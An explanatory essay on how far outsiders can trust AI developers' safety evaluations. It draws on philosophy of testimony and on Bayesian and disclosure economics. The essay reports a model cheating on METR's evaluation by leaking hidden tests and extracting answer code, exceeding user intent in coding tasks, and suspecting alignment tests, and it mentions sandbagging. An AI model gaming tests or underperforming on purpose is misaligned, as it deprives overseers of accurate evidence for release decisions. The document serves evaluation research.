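# Who must inspect an AI developer's safety evaluation and who may rely on its word

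## What a safety evaluation claims, and why its method matters

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tests and analyses used to judge whether an AI model could cause serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models run such evaluations before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A claim in the card, such as that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own, then reaches many people who had no part in the testing. For them the claim is testimony, a statement offered as true that they may believe without checking it themselves.

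Five parties have a stake in that statement. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, runs most of the tests and decides on release. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its evidence. METR, one of the best known, is a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. A regulator, such as the European AI Office, has legal powers over the developer. A business customer builds the model into its own products. The public, including people who never use the model, lives with the consequences. All five may read the statement, but only the developer starts out with the evidence behind it.

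### From a threat to a release decision

Evaluators first pick a way the model could do harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They can't let the harm happen to test for it, so they build proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that should draw on the same skills. They then try to bring out the most the model can do, a step called elicitation, and compare its scores with a threshold. OpenAI, for example, takes its thresholds from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

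*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes much the same sequence and identifies its underlying assumption, that if evaluators cannot get a model to do the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. This inference can fail if the evaluators overlooked a threat, if a model could do the dangerous thing without being able to do the proxy tasks, or if the evaluators did not try hard enough to get the model to do those tasks.

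A model acts through a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and chances to retry, and a clumsy harness or a small budget can hide an ability that a determined user would find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so a score like that is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A test can also be too easy to show a strong model's limits. On 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR (2026) could not put an upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

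Scores can be wrong in other ways. A model may refuse a task it could have done, or recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It may have seen the answers in training. Or it may score well by finding a shortcut instead of doing the task, which mattered a great deal when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

### Four kinds of claim

System cards mix claims that need quite different evidence, and what OpenAI and others have published about Sol contains examples of each.

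Some claims concern what the model can do. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but that in testing it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. An outsider with access to the finished model can test such a claim. One success shows that the ability exists, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not elicit it well. Safety training also makes testing harder, because when a model refuses, testers cannot tell whether it was able to do the task. Barnett and Thiergart therefore think that evaluators may need versions without that training.

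Other claims concern how the model tends to behave when nobody is steering it closely. OpenAI reported that Sol goes beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites the system card's finding that in about one in 400 real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. An outsider can look for such behaviour and may well find some, but nobody can recompute that rate without OpenAI's internal traffic.

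Behaviour is also hard to test because a model may act differently when it notices the test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs, not visible in its answers, that it suspected its alignment was being tested. None of the comparison samples showed such signs.

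Claims about safeguards concern how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against people who want to misuse the model. Outsiders can test much of this by attacking the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk biological prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best-performing models. That figure applies to the set-up SecureBio tested, and customers may get a different set-up. OpenAI generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model run with more computing power. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, perhaps sensibly, and tests the Pro setting separately only where it thinks the difference could matter.

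Finally, some claims are about what the company did, such as how it trained the model, what it monitored, and whether it followed its own policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. No amount of questioning Opus 5.5 can settle whether that is true. METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access to the model and wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) required much more of the company's internal information.

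So an outsider with only the finished model can test its abilities and safeguards fairly well, its behaviour only in part, and the company's conduct hardly at all. But even the most testable kind of claim can prove unreliable, as happened when METR tried to measure what Sol could do.

### One model, three measurements

METR's main yardstick is the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans, so the horizon is not the time a model can work unattended, as people often assume. It also applies mostly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by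 looking at the screen.

The version of the test that METR ran on Sol has 228 tasks. For most of them METR paid skilled people to do the work and recorded their times; for the rest it relied on estimates. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its record of passes and failures. In the form that METR (2026) uses, slightly rearranged, the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

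$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction comes to one half.

Sol cheated during the evaluation. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had run on the same basic harness. It then computed the horizon under three rules.

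| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. An interval that wide suggests that the data are insufficient to answer the question.

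The narrower interval is in some ways more misleading. METR builds its intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval reflects chance in which tasks were in the test and how the attempts went, but not the choice of scoring rule, which METR makes before the sampling begins. A reader could easily mistake 40 hours for a cautious upper limit on Sol's abilities, even though both other estimates are well above it.

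The scoring rule makes a difference of more than twentyfold mostly because the test has so few long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. For a strong model, these few tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. On several of them, Sol cheated in every usable attempt, so discarding the cheats left METR with no data there. Counting the cheats as successes leaves too few failures to show where the model's ability reaches its limit, and the curve extends far past the longest task in the test. METR had warned in May that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

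None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheats as successes credits Sol with work it did not do, and discarding them leaves out the most informative part of the test. METR's usual rule makes sense for comparing how much honest work different models can do, but it treats a model that cheats on a task as unable to do it, when the model might have been able to solve it properly. This matters for safety because the lowest estimate is the most reassuring when the claim is that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and here the usual rule produced the lowest estimate. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a differently worded test might have given a fourth estimate.

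METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement of what Sol could do. It still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-run trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR also said that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

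A customer or official who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate would have placed Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer noted. One who saw only the 270-hour estimate would have thought Sol could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Both numbers accurately reported METR's arithmetic, but neither reader could have known what their number meant. The same problem had arisen a few months earlier, when human review of GPT-5.4's attempts cut its estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These should raise the test's upper limit, but someone must still decide how to score attempts that involve cheating.

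### Inspecting, repeating and relying

The least demanding thing a reader can do with the figure of 11.3 hours is to inspect the result, checking whether the number and its interval support the conclusion. A careful reader would notice that the interval is wide, but would have no way to tell that the estimate depended on a scoring rule.

To find that out, they would have to inspect the method, meaning the tasks, the rule and the attempts that METR marked as cheating. METR's analysis code and data for the horizons it publishes are public, so anyone can fit the curve again. But about 85% of the tasks are private, which helps keep the answers out of training data but also means that few outsiders can judge whether a task was fair or an attempt was really a cheat. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that someone who looked only at the headline figures could hardly have spotted,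 and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Repeating a test can show whether a change in the setup affects the result. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran Claude Opus 4.5 through the same tasks on both systems and got time horizons of 289 and 270 minutes, which is good evidence that the change made little difference for this model. Repetition is much less useful for detecting a flaw that both runs share. A second evaluator who tested Sol with the same tasks and scoring rule might well get about 11 hours again, but would know no more than METR did about whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly.

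Sometimes a party can only take another's word. For example, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks in the test, and Anthropic said it had not.

Inspecting an evaluation means examining how it was done and the evidence behind it, not just reading the stated result. Relying on a statement means believing or acting on it without inspecting its basis. Most people who use an evaluation do both. METR examined Sol's attempts but relied on OpenAI for the other test scores. A customer who reads METR's summary relies on METR's judgement about the cheating and, through METR, on OpenAI's scores.

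## When another party's word is a good reason to believe

People learn most of what they know about medicine, history or distant countries from others, so it is ordinary for a customer to rely on METR's word about Sol, and through METR on OpenAI's. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an assertion is enough to make belief reasonable, or whether the listener also needs evidence that the speaker is worth believing.

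### Earned trust and default trust

David Hume took the stricter view in *Of Miracles* that people have reason to believe witnesses only because experience has taught them that others usually tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. The weight a report deserves therefore depends on how often similar reports have proved true. In *Hume on Miracles*, Parsons quotes Hume's warning signs, which include witnesses who contradict one another, are few in number, or "have an interest in what they affirm".

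But hardly anyone has gathered the evidence Hume asks for. Most people have never checked their own date of birth against anything except other people's word. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) links this worry to C. A. J. Coady and others, who think that neither children nor adults have seen enough for themselves to infer that testimony is generally reliable. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held that people are naturally disposed to believe what they hear, and that otherwise they could accept only a tiny part of it. Tyler Burge, whom Goldman quotes, turned the idea into a rule that a person may by default accept what someone presents as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it.

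Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, concedes that infants learn their language and their first picture of the world by simple trust, so nobody can set aside everything they have learned from others and justify it from scratch. But Fricker thinks nobody needs to, because a listener only has to judge whether a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement, and often knows enough about the speaker's character, circumstances and subject to do so. Since everyone also knows that false statements are common, especially on some subjects, it is gullible to believe a claim merely because someone made it.

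Fricker's alternative lets a listener presume, without a background check, that a speaker is sincere, as long as the listener stays alert for signs of dishonesty and finds none. On everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or what they had for breakfast, the listener may also presume that the speaker knows the answer. But people are often wrong about many other subjects, and on those the listener cannot presume this and needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and situation.

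This position is weakest in its claim that listeners can spot dishonesty. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) reviews the psychological research and concludes that monitoring speakers for lies works no better than blind trust, though people have other ways of uncovering deception outside the laboratory. The objection matters less for a system card, because its readers have no tone of voice to monitor and have to look for evidence elsewhere.

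The two camps nearly agree about safety claims. Fricker would not presume that a developer knows how much a new model can do, because this is far from an everyday subject and specialists get it wrong. A defender of default trust would believe the developer unless there were reasons for doubt, but here there are at least two, because the measurement is difficult and the developer profits from a reassuring answer. On both views, the reader needs further grounds for belief. The dispute matters more for statements that a company could hardly get wrong, such as the date it began training.

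### Relying on experts

Those further grounds need not include the expert's own evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argues that if a person has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, then that person also has good reasons to believe the claim, even if they could not do the research, judge it or perhaps understand it.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If each had insisted on checking everything personally, the result would have been out of date long before they finished. Hardwig concludes that someone who refuses all dependence on experts ends up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it can be rational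 not to think for oneself.

Hardwig's argument has limits that matter for AI evaluations. A chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who holds the evidence, and adding people to the chain doesn't strengthen the case for the original claim. The customer's chain ends partly inside OpenAI. Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter more from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because a fellow expert can test the argument and detect the bias.

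Goldman thinks Hardwig overstates how blind a layperson's trust in experts must be. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think one expert better than another. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could give a novice such reasons. OpenAI's claim that Sol could not attack well-defended targets on its own is a good test of each kind.

**The experts' arguments.** A novice can seldom judge a technical argument directly. But if two experts debate and one answers every objection while the other has no reply, the novice has some indication of who knows more. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without the knowledge. A system card offers less evidence than a debate, since the developer writes it alone and critics lack the internal records they need to press their objections. Still, a reader can check whether the card answers the standard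 objections. It does not if it reports that a model failed a hacking test but omits the budget, the harness or the rate of refusals.

**Agreement from other experts.** A thousand disciples who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. Let *H* be the claim that Sol lacks the ability, *X* the developer's assertion of *H*, and *Y* an evaluator's agreement. In a slightly rearranged form, the support that the two statements give to *H* together is

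$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The middle fraction is the weight of the developer's assertion alone, and the last is the weight the evaluator's agreement adds. If the evaluator is as likely to agree with a mistaken developer as with a correct one, the last fraction equals one and the agreement adds no evidence. This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't simply defer to the developer. METR's judgement that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold drew partly on OpenAI's own scores. If those scores had been wrong, METR might well have made the same error, so to that extent its agreement adds little. The long-run trend in AI progress, which METR tracks itself, gave it a more independent reason.

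**Appraisals by other experts, including formal credentials.** A reader can learn from these that a testing team is skilled, but not whether it had enough time or access on this occasion. They also raise the same independence problem. Goldman regards a credential as a form of agreement, since established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and beliefs those experts consider fundamental. If the whole field elicits models badly, even its most respected members will do so.

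Evidence of a source's interests and biases is often the easiest kind for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with funding from drug companies. The gap could exist without anyone lying, since companies may have funded studies of drugs they already expected to do well, or chosen methods that favoured them. Either way, knowing who paid for a study helps a reader judge its conclusion. OpenAI's interest in releasing Sol is just as plain, but knowing about it is of limited use for comparing developers, because its competitors have the same interest in releasing their own models.

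**Track records.** Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, and he explains how someone with no expertise can use it. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise. Safety claims are much harder to check this way. If someone uses Sol to break into a well-defended network without help, OpenAI's claim was wrong. If nobody is known to have done so, the model may be incapable of it, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody skilled enough may have tried. The developer may also replace the model before much evidence comes in. Where the harm would be severe, waiting for a record of failures is a dangerous way to learn whom to trust.

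An outsider who has only the developer's published statement gets little from four of Goldman's five sources of evidence. The remaining one, the developer's interest, is easy to use and is a reason for caution. The other four become more useful when someone independent can question the developer, run separate tests and record how often its claims prove correct.

### Whether an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

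A reader who finds a developer or evaluator who clearly knows more could weigh that party's opinion against everything else or simply adopt it. Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends adopting it. An epistemic authority, in her sense, is someone whose belief gives the reader a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces the reader's other reasons instead of being added to them. She calls this pre-emption. The reader is justified in treating someone as an authority if the reader conscientiously judges that believing what that person believes is more likely to lead to the truth than trying to work it out alone. Zagzebski also allows a different test, which is whether the belief would survive the reader's own careful reflection. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* sets out, if the authority had believed something else, the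 reader would have had reason to believe that instead.

The best argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose that on some class of questions an expert is right more often than I am. I could form my own view first and then lean towards the expert's. When I end up agreeing, I make mistakes only as often as the expert does, but when I still overrule the expert, I keep my own, higher rate of error. To do as well as the expert, I have to stop overruling. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always pick green and are right 75% of the time. Humans tend to pick green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the actual flashes.

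Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects pre-emption. Her most serious objection is that it can leave a listener with no way to tell that an authority is wrong. Suppose a man regards his pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men. The man has ample evidence against this, but if the pastor's word has replaced that evidence, he has no reason left to find the claim outrageous. A listener who trusts two authorities has a similar problem when they disagree, because choosing the better-supported view would mean weighing evidence again. And a listener who loses faith in an authority after years of deference may have nothing else to go on.

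Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour will rightly trust their own judgement that this is too many, and will stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient is still weighing the advice, since they can only recognise it as absurd by comparing it with other things they know. She also argues that Raz overlooks a possibility: someone could follow the expert every time because the expert's word always outweighs their other reasons, while still counting those reasons. Following the expert except when the advice is highly doubtful should work better than always following it.

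Lackey's argument is the stronger one for safety claims. The reasons to doubt the figure of 11.3 hours for Sol were the wide interval, the cheating and the other two estimates. A reader who set these aside because METR was the expert would have had no way of noticing the problem. Zagzebski's test also compares too few options. I might do better to believe OpenAI than to measure Sol's abilities myself, but I can also suspend judgement or ask whether someone independent has examined them. Raz is right, though, that a layperson who averaged METR's estimate with a personal hunch would usually do worse than one who just took METR's. A sensible reader gives an expert's word great weight but keeps the evidence that might show when it is wrong.

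Lackey herself proposes treating experts as advisers. An expert witness, for example, offers the jury evidence and explains it, but does not dictate the verdict. An adviser must therefore be able to give reasons for a conclusion and respond to challenges, as well as get the conclusion right.

### What a speaker takes on

Richard Moran shifts the focus from the listener to the speaker. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, he distinguishes believing a statement from believing the person who makes it. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees gives me evidence about the temperature, but if you tell me it is 30 degrees, you also offer me your assurance. You freely take responsibility for the truth of what you say, and on Moran's view that is part of what makes your words a reason to believe. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Edward Hinchman similarly argues that a speaker takes on responsibility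 by addressing a particular listener, and is answerable if the listener comes to believe something false as a result.

An attestation is a formal assertion for which a named person or organisation agrees to be answerable. Signing a safety claim establishes who made it, exactly what they claimed and, if the document is well drafted, to whom they owe an explanation if it proves false, though it adds no test results. An unsigned blog post may leave all of that unclear. Signing also gives people more reason to be careful, as Hume would have recognised, because they can be exposed if they are wrong. But an assurance is only as good as the signer's ability to judge whether it is true. A chief executive who signs a statement about biological risk without knowing how the tests were done has accepted responsibility for something they cannot vouch for.

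Lackey shows the problem with this through the case of Matilda, an experienced cancer doctor seeing a patient whose scans came back on her day off. A capable colleague, Nancy, has had time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Nancy is right, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may know it too. But Matilda should not flatly tell the patient that he has pancreatic cancer, because she could not answer his questions about the diagnosis. She could properly say that Nancy had reviewed the scans and diagnosed pancreatic cancer. Similarly, an evaluator that passes on a developer's figures should say whose figures they are, and whoever signs a safety claim should have seen enough of the work to defend it.

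### Competence and candour

Fricker defines a statement as trustworthy when the speaker is both sincere and competent on the matter. Being competent means that if the speaker sincerely asserted the claim on that occasion, it would be true. Competence in this sense is specific to a particular claim, so a brilliant engineer may lack it on a question that nobody has yet worked out how to test.

Sincerity is too weak a requirement for safety claims. A developer could sincerely report the lowest of the three estimates for Sol and leave out the other two. Lackey's idea of the expert as adviser suggests a higher standard, candour. A candid speaker says what they believe and also discloses anything they know that would substantially change how a reasonable listener understood it. METR was candid because it published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them.

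A developer can be completely candid and still lack competence. A team might give a model a small token budget to attack a test network, see it fail, and honestly report that the model cannot do the job. That claim may well be false, because a larger budget might have changed the result. Mistakes like this are particularly hard for an outsider to catch because, as Fricker points out, an honest error gives off fewer signs than a lie.

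When a developer describes its own conduct, it is more likely to lack candor than knowledge. Anthropic was well placed to find out whether it had trained Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's public tasks, so an outsider mainly had to judge whether it would answer candidly. But when a developer claims that no determined attacker could get a dangerous ability out of a model, even a perfectly candid developer may be offering little more than an informed guess.

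A conflict of interest can damage both candour and competence. A company that loses money by delaying a release has an obvious motive to leave out awkward results. The damage to competence is easier to miss. Goldman observes that interests can bias an expert's opinions as well as their statements. A team close to a launch date may search hard for a bug when a model scores alarmingly high, but accept a low score at once. Each decision may look reasonable to the people who make it, yet together they push the estimate down. Punishing lies would not prevent this, but holding the signatory responsible for careless testing might, as might having someone without the same interest decide when to stop looking for bugs.

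### One statement, different recipients

The same statement can give one person good reason to believe it and another person very little, because they have different evidence about the speaker. Goldman imagines a passer-by who announces a sophisticated mathematical proposition. You have good reason to accept it if you recognise the passer-by as a mathematics professor, but not if you see a nine-year-old. Someone who knows that the child is a prodigy has evidence that you lack. Likewise, an evaluator who has worked with a developer for years may know how carefully its security team tests, while a member of the public knows only that the company wants to sell the model.

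A party also has less reason to take someone's word when it could easily check the claim itself. Hardwig excuses the layperson from inspecting the evidence because nobody has the time or training to inspect everything. A regulator with specialists and the power to demand test logs cannot use that excuse so easily.

A recipient needs more evidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm. For example, a firm may want to use Sol to sort invoices, while an official must decide whether releasing Sol is acceptable. Both may think it very likely that Sol cannot carry out a serious cyberattack alone. If they are wrong, the firm's own losses will probably be small, but the official will have endangered many people who had no say in the decision. Philosophers dispute whether high stakes change what it is reasonable to believe or only what it is reasonable to do, but on either view the official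 should ask for more evidence than the firm.

An official's role raises the standard further, because other people will rely on the official in turn. Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, examines groups whose members question outsiders strictly but accept one another's word more readily. This saves a lot of work, but if one member accepts a false claim, it can spread through the whole group because the others check it less carefully. Members may also miss something true because a gatekeeper wrongly rejected it. Stricter checking makes both errors rarer, but to eliminate them, members would have to question one another as closely as they question outsiders, which would save no work. Ólafsson proposes limiting the harm these errors do, in part by having several connected groups that each stay independent enough to judge for themselves.

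## How much an interested party's assurance is worth, with numbers

An official deciding how strictly to question a developer needs to estimate how often a reassuring statement is false and how much a check would help. Nobody has good data on either for AI developers, but made-up figures can still show which facts about a developer or an inspector matter most.

### What a reassuring statement adds

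Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten models of a certain kind exceeds a danger threshold. Suppose also that developers say "below the threshold" for 98% of the models that are below it and 60% of those that are above it. The false assurances occur either because the developer's tests missed the dangerous ability or because the developer chose not to admit what the tests found.

Let *H* be the claim that the model is below the threshold, and *X* the developer's statement that it is. Bayes' rule shows how much the statement should change a reader's mind:

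$$\frac{P(H \mid X)}{P(\text{not } H \mid X)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right, 90/10, gives odds of 9 to 1 before the developer speaks. The second, 98/60, is about 1.63. Multiplying them gives odds of about 14.7 to 1 that the claim is true, or a 6.4% chance that it is false. Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are below the threshold, and the developer says so for 882 of them. It also says that 60 of the 100 dangerous models are below the threshold, so 60 of its 942 reassuring statements, or 6.4%, are false.

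The developer's assurance lowers the estimated risk only from 10% to 6.4%, because this developer would often say the same thing if the model were dangerous. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. Such a signal should change nobody's beliefs. If the developer called every model safe, its statement would be neutral and the estimate would stay at 10%. If it called only 5% of dangerous models safe, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

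Bad news from the same developer would be much stronger evidence. When a model is above the threshold, the developer admits it 40% of the time. If it also reports this 2% of the time when the model is not above the threshold, such a report raises the probability that the model is above it from 10% to about 69%.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent ones. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Even if every reported violation was genuine, 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report, or 56%, were over the limit. A clean report therefore lowered the chance of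 a violation by at most three percentage points. Some audits cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors often did not take them all.

### Who should inspect

Now suppose an inspector examines all 942 of the developer's reassuring statements, catches 80% of the false ones and never rejects a true one. The inspector finds 48 of the 60 false statements. The other 12 remain among the 894 that pass, so the chance that a passing statement is false falls to about 1.3%.

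To see whether this is worth the money, let *C* be the cost of inspecting one statement and *L* the loss avoided by catching a false one. Inspecting them all costs 942*C* and avoids losses of 48*L*, so it pays if *L* is more than about 20 times *C*. In general, if *q* is the chance that a claim is false and *d* the chance that the inspector would catch it, a party should inspect when

$$q \times d \times L > C$$

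A layperson who read the same test logs might catch only 2% of the errors. That would lower the risk by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so reading the logs would be worthwhile only if the potential loss were at least about 785 times the cost of reading them.

| Who is deciding whether to inspect | Chance the claim is false | Chance of catching it | Loss must exceed cost by |
|---|---|---|---|
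| Specialist, when nobody has inspected | 6.4% | 80% | about 20 times |
| Layperson, when nobody has inspected | 6.4% | 2% | about 785 times |
| Second specialist, after a first has passed the claim | 1.3% | 80% | about 93 times |
| Layperson, after a specialist has passed the claim | 1.3% | 2% | about 3,700 times |

If a specialist inspection costs $1 million, a regulator should pay for it when a mistake would cost more than about $20 million, as a serious cyberattack easily could. If reading the logs would take $1,000 worth of a small-firm owner's time, the owner should read them only when at least about $785,000 is at stake. A firm that uses the model to sort invoices seldom has that much to lose, so it is better off relying on someone else's inspection or, if there is none, limiting what it lets the model do. The second specialist's figure of 93 also assumes that a new inspection would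 catch 80% of what the first one missed, but it might catch none of it if it used the same methods.

*L* includes only losses that the inspection could prevent. A member of the public who found an error but could not delay the release, or persuade anyone else to, would prevent very little. An official can do more, and should count the losses of everyone who would be harmed. If 1,000 customer firms each stand to lose a tenth of what an inspection costs, none should pay for one alone, but they should share one because together they stand to lose 100 times its cost.

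The rule also assumes that the inspector never rejects a true claim. Suppose instead that 5% of true claims fail inspection, and that blocking a safe model causes the same loss as releasing a dangerous one. That loss would then have to be about 240 times the cost of inspecting to justify it, because true claims greatly outnumber false ones. Blocking a safe model will usually cause a much smaller loss than a catastrophe would, but a regulator that blocks many safe models still has to count those losses.

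### When talk costs nothing

The illustrative 60% strongly affects these calculations, and it depends partly on what the developer would gain or lose by making a false statement. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk* that one possible outcome is always "babbling", in which the message carries no information. The listener ignores the speaker, who then has no reason to match the message to the truth. When the speaker wants the same yes-or-no decision whatever the truth, babbling is the only stable outcome. A developer that always wanted approval for its model, and risked nothing by lying, would be in this position.

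Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the two sides' interests partly overlap, the speaker can send some information, but only in broad categories. Suppose that a model's safety has a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The regulator wants to act on the true score, while the developer wants it to act as if the score were 0.1 higher. If the regulator believed exact scores, the developer would inflate them, so the regulator cannot rely on them. But the developer can still credibly say whether the score is above or below 0.3.

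The regulator treats a report of "low" as a score of 0.15, the middle of that range, and a report of "high" as 0.65. A developer whose model scores 0.2 wants the regulator to act as if it scored 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the developer has no reason to lie. If it wanted to exaggerate by only 0.01, it could credibly use as many as seven categories, but if it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing from its report.

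Real developers usually have something to lose by lying, because staff may leak the truth, customers may leave, and a disaster would hurt the developer too. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and, at the other, a world in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The developer in this example falls between the two, since it admits to 40% of its dangerous models.

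### Silence about something easy to show

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers the opposite extreme, using the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may say as little as they like, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling.

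Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it. He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few results. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a system card described ten of a developer's fifty tests in detail, a reader could reasonably assume that the other forty results were no better than the worst of the ten.

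Leaving out information can therefore count as evidence against a safety claim. A developer that reports a low hacking score could state in one line how many tokens the model was allowed. If it doesn't, a reader has some reason to suspect that the limit was low. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that when a developer discloses only that an outside review took place, the public learns nothing about what the review found. But if the developer could easily have published a short verdict, leaving it out is a bad sign.

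This inference is much weaker when the developer may not have a clear result to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that a seller with bad news can then stay silent and look like one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose again that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that tests are inconclusive for 20 of the 100, including two dangerous ones. Developers publish the 72 good results and say nothing about the other 28 models. Ten of those 28 are dangerous, so a model whose developer stays silent has about a 36% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% for all models. If every test had given a clear result, only the developers of dangerous models would have stayed silent, and any model without a published result would certainly have been dangerous.

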